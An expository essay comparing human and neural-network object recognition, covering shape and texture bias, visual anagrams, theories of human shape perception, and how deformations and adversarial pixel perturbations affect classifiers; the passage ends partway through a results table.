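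The first row gives only weak support for texture bias. VGG-19's top answer was the texture in 4 of the 40 pictures and the shape in 5. It gave the texture label a higher probability than the shape label in 23. A later paper from the same group, *Configural relations in humans and deep convolutional neural networks*, summarises the result as networks classifying by texture, which is too strong. The shape label had the higher probability for 14 of 20 man-made objects but only 3 of 20 animals. Baker and colleagues suggest that many man-made objects have a distinctive small part, such as the claw of a hammer, while animals differ more in their proportions.

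To test this idea, they took six silhouettes that VGG-19 had recognised (a camel, a hammer, a microphone, a warplane, a shirt and a violin) and made two altered versions of each. In one, they rearranged the parts but kept most of the local contours. In the other, they kept the overall shape but gave the outline a saw-toothed edge. Ten people saw each version for one second and wrote down what they thought it was.

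VGG-19 had the correct label among its top five answers for five of the six scrambled objects, while people named 23% of them. The result was reversed for the saw-toothed objects, of which people named 92% and VGG-19 named none. Its answers for these included poodle and curly-coated retriever, so it apparently treated the teeth as curly fur.

The test used only six pictures, and the comparison with people is uneven because the network had five guesses and people had one. Every person remarked that the scrambled objects were not real examples of their category, which is arguably the right answer. Scrambling also lowered the network's probabilities, which were on average 2.26 times as high for the intact objects. Still, the result shows that VGG-19 could often recognise objects without the correct arrangement of their parts.

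The saw-toothed objects are weaker evidence that the network has no global shape information. It may have had some, but the strong evidence for fur outweighed it. Baker and colleagues call this the latency problem, and Hermann and colleagues showed that it is real by recovering shape from inside a texture-biased network.

Baker and colleagues also cite adversarial examples as a sign that networks ignore global shape, because the perturbation changes the label but not the object's shape. But, as with Borji's edge maps, a network that used global shape might be unable to recover it from the perturbed pixels. The inference also cannot support the texture explanation, because it would be circular to use adversarial examples to establish the fault that is supposed to explain them.

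### How far small patches can go

A network could neglect arrangement because it cannot represent it, or because its training never required it. Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, provide evidence for the second possibility. Their BagNets are the patch-based networks that Geirhos and Michaelis used to check their stylised pictures. A BagNet computes 2,048 features for each small patch, turns them into evidence for every class with a linear classifier, and averages over all patches:

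$$\ell_c(x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{p=1}^{N} w_c \cdot f(x_p)$$

Here $f(x_p)$ is the list of features for patch $p$, $w_c$ holds the weights for class $c$, and $\ell_c$ is the total evidence for that class. The formula doesn't include the positions of the patches. With patches 17 pixels wide, the correct ImageNet label was among the top five predictions 80.5% of the time, about as often as for AlexNet. With patches 33 pixels wide, each about 2% of the picture, this rose to 87.6%.

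Many of the informative patches show small parts rather than textures. BagNets recognise flamingos by their beaks. They often recognise the tench, a large fish, by human fingers against a greenish background, because people are often photographed holding one. A network can therefore do well on ImageNet with local evidence alone, and ordinary training does little to make it learn anything more global.

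Brendel and Bethge then asked whether ordinary networks work in a similar way. They used a texture-synthesis program to scramble photographs while preserving the statistics of a network's filter responses. VGG-16's accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%, although people found the scrambled pictures much harder to recognise. This test favours VGG-16 because the program is designed to preserve the kind of evidence VGG-16 computes. The same method fails for ResNet and DenseNet, another family of deep convolutional networks.

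Another test relied on how a BagNet adds up evidence from separate patches of an image. For a BagNet, five loose wheels would be better evidence of a bicycle than one whole bicycle. Hiding several patches that are far enough apart therefore reduces the evidence by the sum of the losses from hiding each patch alone. VGG-16 came close to this rule for patches more than 30 pixels apart, but deeper and more accurate networks followed it less closely. So even in 2019, the finding that VGG networks ignore arrangement was a poor guide to convolutional networks in general.

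Baker and colleagues suspected that convolutional networks would fail to classify objects by global shape even when trained to do so. *A novel feature-scrambling approach reveals the capacity of convolutional neural networks* (2022) argues that such networks can learn spatial relations. Both claims can be true if a network can learn some relations between parts without being able to recognise objects by global shape alone.

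### Frankenstein silhouettes

Baker and Elder (2022), in *Deep learning models fail to capture the configural nature of human shape*, repeated the scrambling test in a more controlled form, with animal silhouettes. Baker's data set *Deep Learning Models Fail to Capture the Holistic Nature of Human Shape* (2022) lists three conditions: whole, fragmented and "Frankenstein". Baker and Elder made the Frankenstein silhouettes in the same way as the first bear above, by flipping the lower half and stitching it back on. This change made people less accurate but left the networks' accuracy largely unchanged.

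According to AZoLifeSciences' *DCNNs are insensitive to object configuration* (2022), changes intended to make the networks more brain-like did not help, and no network could accurately predict people's answers from trial to trial. Elder speculates that networks would need to learn a broader range of tasks than naming objects.

Doshi and colleagues object that flipping half of a symmetrical shape changes nothing, and that black-and-white silhouettes may hide subtle differences in arrangement. The halves are also large, so a network could use the arrangement of ears, muzzle and back within the upper half and still fail to detect that the legs point the wrong way.

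*Differential sensitivity of humans and deep networks to the amplitude and phase* describes the gap between people and networks in terms of frequencies. An outline can be written as a sum of waves, where low frequencies give the coarse form and high frequencies give the small wiggles. People are much more sensitive than networks to the low frequencies. In a new experiment, the researchers removed or scrambled the finer components of animal silhouettes and compared how 68 people, ResNet-50 and two transformers classified them.

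### Visual anagrams

Doshi and colleagues wanted pictures that a network could not classify from local evidence. Their visual anagrams consist of 16 square patches that form, say, a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in another. They made these with a diffusion model, which turns random noise into a picture step by step. At each step, the model calculated one change that would make the picture more like one animal and another that would make the rearranged picture more like the other, then combined the two changes. All the pictures had the same black paint texture on a grey background.

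The test has 72 pairs and nine possible animals. A network gets credit for a pair only if it labels both pictures correctly:

$$\text{CSS} = \frac{\text{pairs with both labels correct}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

Random guessing would give a configural shape score (CSS) of 1/81, or about 1.2%. A classifier that ignored arrangement entirely would give both pictures the same label and score zero.

| Network | Configural shape score |
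|---|---|
| BagNet with 33-pixel patches | 5.5% |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 16.7% |
| ViT-B/16, trained on labels | 23.6% |
| ViT-B/16, trained on labels, rotary position encoding | 51.4% |
| DINOv2-B/14 | 61.1% |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | 77.8% |
| EVA-CLIP G/14 | 77.8% |

The best families are vision transformers trained without labels (DINOv2) or trained to match pictures with captions (SigLIP and EVA-CLIP). Their highest scores approach those of people, who saw each picture for 750 milliseconds. Accuracy on ImageNet doesn't explain the ranking, since SigLIP ViT-B/16 and the plain ViT-B/16 have nearly the same accuracy (75.0% and 76.4%). Doshi and colleagues attribute the high scores to training objectives that link small parts of a picture to the whole. DINOv2, for example, learns to produce matching descriptions of small and larger crops of a picture. But these families also learned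 from far more pictures, probably including many paintings, so the objective may not be the only cause. Position encoding also affects the score. Rotary encoding, which represents where patches lie relative to each other, more than doubled the score of ViT-B/16.

To find out how DINOv2-B/14 solved the anagrams, Doshi and colleagues restricted self-attention in one layer at a time. When each patch could exchange information only with patches within two steps of it, the score fell sharply, especially in the middle layers. When they blocked these nearby exchanges and kept the distant ones, the score barely changed.

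They also compared the networks' internal descriptions of different pictures. In EVA-CLIP's early layers, a wolf and an elephant made of the same patches had similar descriptions. By the later layers, the descriptions of two wolves made of different patches were more alike. In ResNet-50, sharing patches made descriptions more alike than showing the same animal did, in every layer. ResNet-50 still solved 12 of the 72 pairs, which would be impossible without some sensitivity to arrangement or to new features where patches meet. BagNets can also use features where patches meet, but the best of them solved only 4 pairs. The finding that VGG-19 had no access to global shape therefore doesn't clearly apply to ResNet-50.

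The BagNet control rules out seam features up to 33 pixels wide, but several neighbouring patches could still form a recognisable head. A high score therefore shows that a network uses arrangement over a longer distance than a BagNet can, but not that it uses the whole outline. The researchers acknowledge that the diffusion model limits the kinds of arrangement they could test. The ranking is stable, since scores on a larger set of 1,440 pairs correlated with the original scores at 0.99.

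### Shape bias and global shape

Anagram scores follow shape bias only loosely. The correlation across the 86 models was 0.64, so one score accounts for about 41% of the variation in the other. Doshi and colleagues used a version of shape bias that also rises when a model gets more shapes right, which should bring the two scores closer together. Even so, training on stylised pictures raised shape bias a great deal but hardly changed the anagram score. The same was true of top-k sparsity, which keeps only the strongest responses in each layer.

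Kim and colleagues found a likely reason in 2026. They compared networks' accuracy on the shapes in cue-conflict images with their accuracy on edge drawings and silhouettes, category by category. Accuracy on the cue-conflict shapes correlated mainly with accuracy on edge drawings, and not with accuracy on silhouettes. A network can therefore score high on shape bias by responding to short contours.

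Human shape perception also involves more than success on anagrams. People can recognise an object from scattered pieces of its contour by joining them across the gaps. *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision* (2025) tested this ability in 50 people and more than 1,000 models. People still reached 50% accuracy with only 35% of the contour fragments, while most models struggled. *Contour integration in humans and CNNs* describes a similar experiment with 12 possible answers. People scored between about 20% and 80%, depending on the fragmentation, and most models did only slightly better than chance. Networks may fail here partly because their training included few such pictures, as with Baker and colleagues' outlines. In *When Models See Wholes*, presented at a conference in May 2026, Doshi, Fel and colleagues still treated it as an open question whether any current architecture supports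 human-like holistic shape perception.

### Two versions of the texture explanation

Local and global shape are separable, so we can distinguish two versions of the texture explanation for why networks are fragile. In the texture version, networks rely on repeating surface patterns, while people rely on shape. In the global-shape version, networks rely on local evidence of any kind, including short contours, while people rely on how the parts fit together.

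Evidence against the texture version need not count against the global-shape version. Burgert and colleagues found that standard networks depend heavily on local shape, which counts against the texture version but is what the global-shape version predicts. Networks trained on stylised pictures have a high shape bias, so if one remained easy to attack, that would also count against the texture version. A defender of the global-shape version could reply that such training barely improves the use of arrangement.

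That defence means the global-shape version needs its own evidence. If it is right, networks that solve anagrams well should be harder to attack than comparable networks that solve them badly, even when neither group has had adversarial training. Doshi and colleagues found that the anagram score predicted robustness to random noise better than shape bias did, with a correlation of 0.81 compared with 0.62. But they did not test whether it predicted accuracy under adversarial attack.

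Adversarially trained networks had flat anagram scores, so such training can make a network more robust without teaching it to use arrangement. This is a problem for the global-shape version. Global shape might still offer another route to robustness, but in EVA-CLIP, arrangement began to matter only past the middle layers, so an attacker who corrupts the earlier responses also corrupts what the later layers use to work out the arrangement.

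## How people recognise objects that have been deformed

According to the texture explanation, people recognise objects by shape, even when an object bends or someone redraws it. Everyday experience supports this, since people can recognise a cat whether it is curled up or stretched out, and a chair from a few pen strokes. In *MindSet*, a collection of 30 psychological experiments adapted for testing networks, Biscione, Montero and colleagues (2024) note that people can easily identify line drawings the first time they see any, citing a 1962 study of a single child, while networks need training on such drawings to do as well.

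People's tolerance for deformation must have limits, though, because someone who accepted every deformation couldn't tell a cat from a dog. Psychologists have proposed several accounts of what people store about an object's shape, and these accounts predict that people will tolerate different deformations.

### Parts, skeletons and views

*Recognition-by-Components* (Biederman, 1987) proposed that the visual system divides an object where its outline turns sharply inwards, as at the join between a cup and its handle. It then describes the object as an arrangement of simple volumes, called geons, such as blocks, cylinders, wedges and cones. Biederman thought that at most 36 kinds of geon would be enough. The arrangement matters as much as the parts. A cup and a bucket both consist of a cylinder and a curved tube, but the tube joins the cup at the side and the bucket at the top.

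The visual system finds geons by relying on non-accidental properties, which are properties of edges that rarely depend on viewpoint, such as whether an edge is straight or curved. A straight edge looks straight from any angle, and a curved one looks curved from nearly every angle. The degree of curvature is a metric property because it changes as the object turns. Biederman's theory therefore predicts that people will tolerate rotation in depth, missing parts and moderate changes in length or curvature, as long as they can still make out a few geons and how they fit together. People should have trouble when a deformation turns one geon into another, changes the relation between two geons or hides the places where they meet.

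Macmillan's textbook figure *Support for Biederman's recognition-by-components theory* illustrates some of the evidence. An aeroplane made of nine parts is still recognisable when only four or two remain. Biederman also removed pieces of line drawings. People recognised the objects when the connections between neighbouring parts survived, but not when these were missing. This shows that the connections are informative, though any theory that requires people to find the parts first would predict the same result. Biederman's theory also struggles with objects such as apples and pears, which have few edges or corners but are easy to tell apart. Biederman replied that a secondary process handles such cases, but this makes the theory harder to refute.

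Skeletal accounts deal more directly with bending. An object's skeleton is a set of lines running down the middle of its parts. For a flat shape, it consists of the centres of all the circles that fit inside the outline and aren't contained in a larger circle that also fits. These centres and the circles' radii are enough to reconstruct the outline. An animal's skeleton, in this sense, has roughly one branch for each limb. When a leg bends, its branch bends but keeps its length and joins the trunk at the same place. If people recognise objects by their skeletons, they should therefore tolerate bending and changes of surface, but not a leg attached to the neck.

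An exact skeleton is fragile in another way, because every small bump on the outline adds a branch. People could still name most of Baker and colleagues' saw-toothed silhouettes, so if people use skeletons, they must ignore the minor branches.

Evidence for skeletons comes from infants as well as adults. *Perception of an object's global shape is best described by a model* finds that a skeletal model best describes how infants perceive global shape. On one theory, children learn to attend to shape by learning names such as "dog", much as a network learns from labels. If infants are already sensitive to global shape before they know many names, learning names cannot fully explain why people attend to shape.

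View-based accounts assume that people store the positions of an object's features in one or more views, and compare new pictures with these. Tolerance should then depend on how far a picture departs from the nearest stored view, so people should cope with small changes of any kind, but with large ones only if they have seen something similar before. *Pixels, voxels, and views* (2018) summarises two supporting studies. Tarr and Pinker found that people's perception of flat symbols depended largely on the viewer's coordinates. McMullen and Farah confirmed this for line drawings, but also found that coordinates attached to the object seemed to matter more when the object was familiar.

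### Changing a relation and changing a position

These accounts differ most sharply on what happens when one part of an object moves. A relational deformation changes the spatial relations between parts, for instance by moving one part from above another to below it. A coordinate deformation moves parts at least as far but preserves those relations.

Consider a figure drawn in white lines, one pixel thick, on a black background:

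- The beam is a horizontal line 60 pixels long.
- The tick is a vertical line 10 pixels tall, standing on the right-hand end of the beam.
- The post is a vertical line 30 pixels tall, standing on the beam 10 pixels from its left-hand end.
- The arm is a horizontal line 10 pixels long, pointing right from the top of the post.

For a relational deformation, move the tick down by 11 pixels, so that it hangs from the end of the beam instead of standing on it. Ten pixels turn black and ten others turn white. For a coordinate deformation, leave the tick alone and slide the post and the arm 15 pixels to the right. The post still stands on the beam, to the left of the tick, and the arm still points right from the top of the post. But now 40 pixels turn black and 40 turn white. With black as 0 and white as 1, the L2 distances from the original figure are:

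$$d_{\text{relational}} = \sqrt{20} \approx 4.5 \qquad d_{\text{coordinate}} = \sqrt{80} \approx 8.9$$

A classifier that compared pixels would rate the figure with the hanging tick as closer to the original. Biederman's theory implies the opposite, because only the hanging tick changes the description of the object. A skeletal account makes no firm prediction. The tick is still a branch at the end of the beam, and turning it over resembles bending a limb, so the answer depends on whether the skeleton records the directions of its branches.

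Hummel and Stankiewicz (1996), in *Categorical relations in shape perception*, taught people to recognise a set of objects, then tested whether they could tell those objects from similar distractors. Some of the objects consisted of connected straight lines, like the figure above. To make a relational distractor, the researchers moved one line from above to below the line it was connected to, or the other way round. To make a coordinate distractor, they moved two lines together so that all the relations stayed the same.

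In all five experiments, people were more likely to confuse objects that shared relations than objects that shared coordinates. Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision*, write that people often mistook distractors with changed coordinates for the originals, but rarely mistook those with changed relations. This was true of flat and three-dimensional objects. Hurried viewing alone doesn't explain the result, because it persisted when people could look for as long as they liked, and even when the researchers trained them to tell the objects from the distractors.

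These results count against any account in which people store only coordinates. A view-based account could still explain them if each stored view also recorded relations, but it would then share the main idea of the competing account. The participants had only just learned these objects, and people may represent the shapes of objects they have known for years, such as cats and chairs, differently.

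### Networks and the same deformations

People may be sensitive to relations because relations help tell categories apart. If so, a network trained to name objects should acquire the same sensitivity. In *Human Shape Representations Are Not an Emergent Property of Learning to Classify* (2023), Malhotra, Dujmović and colleagues tested this on convolutional networks trained in several ways.

Researchers first examined how networks trained to label large sets of objects internally represented the originals and their variants. Biscione and colleagues report that two standard convolutional networks treated relational and coordinate variants as equally similar to the originals. Bowers and colleagues report that even networks trained on Hummel and Stankiewicz's figures mistook both kinds of variant for the originals.

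Malhotra and colleagues then controlled the deformations more precisely and compared networks with people. The number of changed relations best predicted people's behaviour, whereas the networks were equally sensitive to all changes. Even when the researchers altered the training pictures so that only relations identified the category, the networks didn't become more sensitive to relations in general. The networks might still have learned the particular relations that identified the categories in training.

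Malhotra and colleagues suggest that people try to work out what object in the world produced the image on the retina. On this view, people take a changed relation as a sign that the object itself has changed, whereas a network trained to classify needs only some pattern that predicts the label. This explanation fits the results, but the experiments don't test it directly. They show that learning to classify was not enough to make these networks treat changed relations as people do. Other kinds of training might be.

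The result also matters for attempts to train networks to favour shape, because a network could name the shape in every cue-conflict image and still represent that shape as a set of positions. *The contrasting shape representations that support object recognition in humans and CNNs*, an earlier version of the work by Malhotra, Dujmovic and colleagues, accepts that a shape bias is desirable in a model of human vision.

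Newer architectures don't seem to have removed the difference. Biscione and colleagues tested 15 networks from six families, including vision transformers and some networks trained on pictures with captions. They recreated one set of Hummel and Stankiewicz's figures and measured how similar each network's responses to an original and a variant were. A common measure is the cosine similarity:

$$\text{similarity}(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$$

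Here $a$ and $b$ are the lists of one layer's responses to the two pictures. If a network responds as people do, the original should be more similar to its coordinate variant than to its relational variant. The researchers didn't find this pattern, even though they reported the layer with the largest effect in each network.

The same networks were more sensitive to non-accidental than to metric changes, as people are. They also showed signs of completing partly hidden shapes, so they probably didn't fail simply because they couldn't process artificial pictures. But the relational test uses few figures, and a network can respond similarly to two figures internally without confusing them in its final answer. Biscione and colleagues have no doubt that networks could learn to pass many of the tests in their collection.

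This is compatible with the high scores that DINOv2 and EVA-CLIP achieved on visual anagrams. Rearranging the patches of a wolf to form an elephant moves them a long way across the picture, so a network that stored only their approximate positions could tell the two apart. A high score therefore doesn't show whether the network represents the arrangement by relations between patches or by their coordinates. Networks may use global shape without tolerating the same deformations as people do.

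### Limits of human tolerance

People can recognise a face stretched to four times its normal width or height, one of several examples Bowers and colleagues give of human tolerance for distortion. Stretching greatly alters the face's proportions but leaves the eyes above the nose and the nose above the mouth, so a relational account predicts that people will still recognise it. But a view-based system that could rescale its stored pictures would also recognise the face.

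People have more trouble with upside-down faces. In the Thatcher effect, first demonstrated with a photograph of Margaret Thatcher, a face whose eyes and mouth have been inverted looks grotesque when upright, but people notice the change much less when the whole face is upside down. So people's sensitivity to the relations between parts depends on orientation, at least for faces. Psychologists haven't settled whether the same is true for other objects.

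Rotation in depth is harder still, because it hides some parts and foreshortens others. In *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024) tested people and networks on three-dimensional computer models of 51 kinds of object, shown without a background. They rendered each object upright and in 180 random orientations, then selected the pictures using EfficientNet, a network known to be unusually good with strange poses. The final set contained 51 upright objects, 51 rotated objects that EfficientNet labelled correctly and 45 that it mislabelled.

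For each picture, people and networks chose between the correct label and a wrong one that EfficientNet had scored as plausible, so guessing would give 50%. Half of the 24 people saw each picture for 40 milliseconds and the other half for 150 milliseconds. A flickering pattern followed each picture to interrupt further processing. The same people then repeated the task with no time limit and took about two seconds per picture. The table shows how often people, five vision networks and several models that handle both pictures and text chose correctly.

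| | Upright | Rotated |
|---|---|---|
| People, unlimited time | 98.0% | 98.9% |
| People, 150 milliseconds | 98.0% | 88.4% |
| People, 40 milliseconds | 90.2% | 69.8% |
| Five vision networks, average | 99.6% | 67.1% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 92.2% | 45.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.1% | 62.5% |
| SigLIP | 98.0% | 84.0% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 84.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 98.0% | 96.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100% | 97.7% |

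People recognised rotated objects as well as upright ones when they had enough time, but with only 40 milliseconds they did about as badly as the vision networks. They had already seen the pictures briefly before the untimed test, but the researchers expected this to make little difference because the task was so easy.

On the rotated pictures that EfficientNet had labelled correctly, people still scored nearly 100%, compared with 82% for the best vision network. The gap therefore isn't explained by the use of EfficientNet to choose the pictures, which could have biased the test against networks. The artificial look of the pictures doesn't explain it either, since all five networks scored above 90% when the objects were tilted by only 10 degrees.

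The exceptions are two commercial Gemini models, which by 2024 could already match people who had unlimited time. Difficulty with unusual poses is therefore not a general feature of neural networks. Unlike the vision networks, the Gemini models received the two possible answers together with the picture and could use them when interpreting it, as people could. GPT-4o and Claude also received the answers but did worse, so this advantage cannot fully explain Gemini's success.

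Similar accuracy can also conceal different mistakes. To compare them, Ollikka and colleagues calculated error consistency, which measures whether two observers succeed and fail on the same pictures more often than chance would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the share of pictures on which both observers are right or both are wrong, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the share expected by chance. Two observers who are each right 70% of the time would agree on 58% of pictures by chance ($0.7^2 + 0.3^2$). If they agreed on 79%, their error consistency would be 0.5. The vision networks' errors were significantly more consistent with each other than with the errors of people who had seen the pictures for 40 milliseconds.

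Some individual mistakes suggest a reason. The vision networks labelled a rotated stretcher as a matchstick, perhaps because its legs look like matchsticks, while people mostly chose correctly. The networks did better on a jellyfish, perhaps because people saw only a dome that could equally be a lampshade. Ollikka and colleagues conclude that people rely more on overall structure and networks more on detail, even when people have very little time. They base this on a handful of pictures, and acknowledge that a proper test would vary the objects' texture separately from their structure.

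### Why unusual poses take time

In 1985 Jolicoeur found that people took longer to name a sketch the further it was turned from upright, with the extra time proportional to the angle. This fits a view-based account, in which people must align what they see with a stored view. But turning a picture on its side also changes "above" into "beside", so a relational account can explain some of the delay.

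Many of the pictures that people found hard to recognise after a brief glimpse showed an object, such as a violin or a corkscrew, with its long axis pointing towards the viewer. All the main accounts predict this difficulty, because the pose hides parts, shrinks the skeleton and looks unlike any familiar view. The outline of a violin seen end-on is also uninformative. Baker, Cutler and colleagues point out in *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently* that contours inside the object, shading and shadows also convey shape, especially from unusual viewpoints. People who recognise such a picture when given enough time are probably using more than the outline, so silhouette experiments capture only part of what people know about shape.

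The extra time may let people gather more evidence. It may also let later stages of the visual system send signals back to earlier ones. Ollikka and colleagues cite evidence that signals travel mainly in one direction for about the first 80 milliseconds, and that feedback becomes important after that. A pattern shown after 40 milliseconds would interrupt that feedback, while one shown after 150 milliseconds would leave time for some of it. The experiment cannot separate these explanations, but either would mean that people's tolerance comes partly from further processing as well as from how they store shapes.

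The premise that people recognise objects by shape therefore holds, with qualifications. People represent at least some shapes by the relations between their parts, which makes them tolerant of many deformations but not all. Orientation and viewing time affect that tolerance, and no single account of shape explains all the findings.

None of these experiments tested small pixel perturbations. Even moving the tick in the line figure changes 20 pixels by the full range between black and white, a far larger change per pixel than an L-infinity budget of 8/255 allows. A perturbation within this budget does not move any part or reverse any relation between parts. But describing objects by their parts protects people only if their visual system still finds the right parts in the perturbed image, and experiments with clean, clearly visible figures cannot show whether it does.

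## Deformations and pixel perturbations compared

The texture explanation assumes that whatever lets people tolerate deformations also protects them from adversarial perturbations. Deformations and adversarial perturbations change the pixel values a classifier receives in very different ways, but the assumption is easy to accept because both changes look minor to us.

### Moving pixels and adding a pattern

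Write $x(s)$ for the brightness of a picture at position $s$. A deformation moves brightness from place to place according to a displacement field $\tau$, which assigns an arrow to every position. A perturbation leaves everything where it is and adds a pattern $\delta$:

$$x_\tau(s) = x\big(s-\tau(s)\big) \qquad\qquad x'(s) = x(s)+\delta(s)$$

One can always rewrite a deformation as a perturbation by subtracting the old picture from the new one. The resulting pattern is usually far too large for any common budget, though. Take a grey picture of 224 by 224 pixels, with values from 0 to 1, whose left half is black and whose right half is white. Shifting the edge by one pixel changes one column of 224 pixels by the full range. Compare this with changing every pixel by 8/255:

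$$d_{\text{shift}} = \sqrt{224 \times 1^2} \approx 15 \qquad\qquad d_{\text{perturbation}} = \sqrt{224^2 \times (8/255)^2} \approx 7$$

The harmless shift is about twice as large in L2 and about 32 times as large in L-infinity. To stay within 8/255, the edge could move by only about a thirtieth of a pixel, which would slightly change the grey level of one column.

Conversely, no small deformation can reproduce the perturbation. A one-pixel deformation of this picture changes only the pixels next to the edge, because moving black onto black has no effect, while a perturbation can change all 50,176 pixels.

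It is therefore easy to design a classifier that tolerates the shift and fails under the perturbation. Suppose it relies partly on a checkerboard score, which gives the pixels alternating weights of +1 and −1 and adds up their weighted brightness. The weights cancel within each column, so the score is 0 both before and after the shift. Even a jagged shift that moved the edge on every other row would change it by only 112. An attacker with a budget of 8/255 can lighten the black pixels with positive weights and darken the white pixels with negative ones. These tiny changes to half of all the pixels add up, as in Goodfellow and colleagues' linear argument, and raise the score by $25{,}088 \times 8/255 \approx 787$.

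### What stability to deformation guarantees

The checkerboard score is contrived, so a fairer test is a representation designed to tolerate deformations. *Group Invariant Scattering* (Mallat, 2011) builds the best-known example, the scattering transform, from wavelets, which are short waves that each respond to detail of one size and direction. The transform filters the picture with many wavelets, takes the absolute values of the responses and averages them over a region. Averaging discards detail, so the transform also filters the absolute values with more wavelets and repeats the procedure. The result resembles a convolutional network with filters chosen in advance.

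Mallat wanted a representation $\Phi$ that ignores shifts of the whole picture and changes little when the picture bends. The second requirement is a bound:

$$\|\Phi(x_\tau)-\Phi(x)\| \;\le\; C\,\|x\|\,\Big(\sup|\nabla\tau| + \sup|H\tau|\Big)$$

Here $C$ is a constant and $\|x\|$ is the length of the picture as a vector. The gradient $\nabla\tau$ measures how differently neighbouring points move, and $H\tau$, the matrix of second derivatives, measures how abruptly that difference varies. The bound doesn't include how far the points move. A uniform shift has a gradient of zero, so the representation must not change. Stretching a picture by 1% from its centre gives a gradient of 0.01 everywhere and second derivatives of zero. The representation may then change by at most $0.01\,C\|x\|$, although pixels at the border of a 224-pixel picture move by more than a pixel.

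A representation can be unaffected by shifts and still violate this bound. The strengths of a picture's frequencies, for example, stay the same when the whole picture shifts. But stretching the picture by a small factor $s$ moves a frequency $\xi$ by $s\xi$, so even a slight stretch produces a large change for very fine stripes. Wavelets avoid this because those that respond to finer detail also cover a wider band of frequencies. Mallat proved that the scattering transform, averaged over a finite window, is stable to smooth deformations and approaches full invariance to shifts as the window grows.

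The scattering transform is also stable to added patterns, since it never increases the distance between two pictures:

$$\|\Phi(x+\delta)-\Phi(x)\| \le \|\delta\|$$

This does not by itself give the protection that the texture explanation needs, because a classifier still has to turn the list of numbers $\Phi$ into a label. If the classifier scores each label with a weighted sum of those numbers, a perturbation $\delta$ can change a score by up to $\|w\|\,\|\delta\|$, where $\|w\|$ is the length of the weight vector. A classifier separating two similar breeds of dog may need large weights on small differences, and an attacker can exploit those weights.

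Suppose the representations of two such dogs are a distance of 2 apart. The label must change somewhere between them, but the bound allows a perturbation of L2 length 7 to move the representation by up to 7. The perturbation may move it less far, or in a direction that doesn't change the label, but the mathematics does not rule out a change of label. The stability bounds limit how far a representation moves, but robustness also depends on how far it must move before the label changes.

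In principle, the same weights could make a classifier fragile to deformations. Ordinary training probably gives some protection against them, because photographs show cats in many poses and the classifier has to give them all one label. The photographs don't contain patterns fitted to the classifier's weights, so training probably doesn't give the same protection against adversarial pixel perturbations.

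### Stability in trained networks

Petrini, Favero and colleagues (2021), in *Relative stability toward diffeomorphisms indicates performance in deep nets*, measured how networks respond to both kinds of change. They generated random smooth deformations that moved pixels by about one pixel on average. For comparison, they added random noise $\eta$ to the same pictures, with the same L2 size as the change that the deformations made. Their measure is the ratio of the two effects on the network's output $f$:

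$$R = \frac{\text{typical } \|f(x_\tau)-f(x)\|^2}{\text{typical } \|f(x+\eta)-f(x)\|^2}$$

Before training, $R$ was about 1, so the networks responded to deformations as strongly as to noise. Training reduced $R$ to between about 0.01 and 0.1 in modern convolutional networks on MNIST, CIFAR-10, ImageNet and a set of clothing pictures. In simpler networks, $R$ mostly stayed near 1 or rose above it. Across 15 architectures trained on CIFAR-10, $R$ and the error rate on new pictures had a correlation of 0.97 on logarithmic scales. The error rate was roughly $0.2\sqrt{R}$, so a network with an $R$ of 0.01 would mislabel about 2% of pictures.

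A network can lower $R$ by responding less to deformations or by responding more to noise. To find out which had happened, Petrini and colleagues trained networks on different numbers of pictures. With more pictures, sensitivity to noise always increased, while sensitivity to deformations increased in some cases and decreased in others. They conclude that better classifiers are more sensitive to small perturbations, and suggest this is because a good classifier has to change its output steeply near the boundary between two categories.

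Here, networks became relatively more tolerant of deformations while their sensitivity to noise rose. If tolerance of deformations brought tolerance of pixel changes, one would expect both sensitivities to fall. However, the comparison is between networks trained on different amounts of data, and noise sensitivity was not tracked through a single training run. The noise was also random rather than worst-case.

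### Attacks that deform

The distinction between typical and worst cases also applies to deformations. *ADef* (Alaifari, Alberti and Gauksson, 2018) looks for the smallest deformation that changes a network's label. The attack calculates how the output would respond if each pixel moved slightly, by multiplying the output's gradient with respect to the pixel's brightness by the local slope of brightness in the picture. It therefore works mainly along edges. It then smooths the displacement field, deforms the picture and repeats until the label changes.

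An attack counted as successful if it fooled the network without moving any pixel more than three pixels. It succeeded on 98.9% of the ImageNet photographs that Inception-v3, a convolutional network, had classified correctly, and on 99.8% of those that ResNet-101 had. The largest displacement in a successful attack averaged about 0.6 pixels. ResNet-101 is one of the architectures in which Petrini and colleagues found relative stability, so a network can cope well with random deformations and still fail under smaller ones chosen by an attacker.

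Smoothing the deformations much more heavily cut the attack's success rate against Inception-v3 from 98.9% to 67.5%, and the successful attacks needed about twice the displacement. This is consistent with Mallat's bound, which emphasises $\nabla\tau$. An attack that can move neighbouring pixels in different directions has some of the freedom of a pixel perturbation, at least along edges, and is quite different from a smooth deformation such as bending a cat's leg.

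Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples*, included smoothness in the attack's objective:

$$\min_{\tau}\; L_{\text{attack}}(x_\tau) + \lambda \sum_{p}\sum_{q \text{ next to } p} \|\tau_p-\tau_q\|$$

The first term is small when the network gives the label the attacker wants. The second increases whenever a pixel $p$ moves differently from its neighbour $q$, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of this term. The attack succeeded at least 98.8% of the time against the networks Xiao and colleagues tested on MNIST and CIFAR-10. According to *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), people in their study found the deformed pictures more similar to the originals than pictures from two pixel-based attacks were.

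Rotating and shifting a picture can also fool a network. In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) allowed rotations of up to 30 degrees and shifts of up to about 10% of the picture's width and height. They tried 775 combinations of 31 angles, five horizontal positions and five vertical positions, and kept any that fooled the network. Accuracy on ImageNet fell from 76% to 31%. The table shows their results for a ResNet on CIFAR-10.

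| Training | Unaltered pictures | Random rotation and shift | Worst of 775 |
|---|---|---|---|
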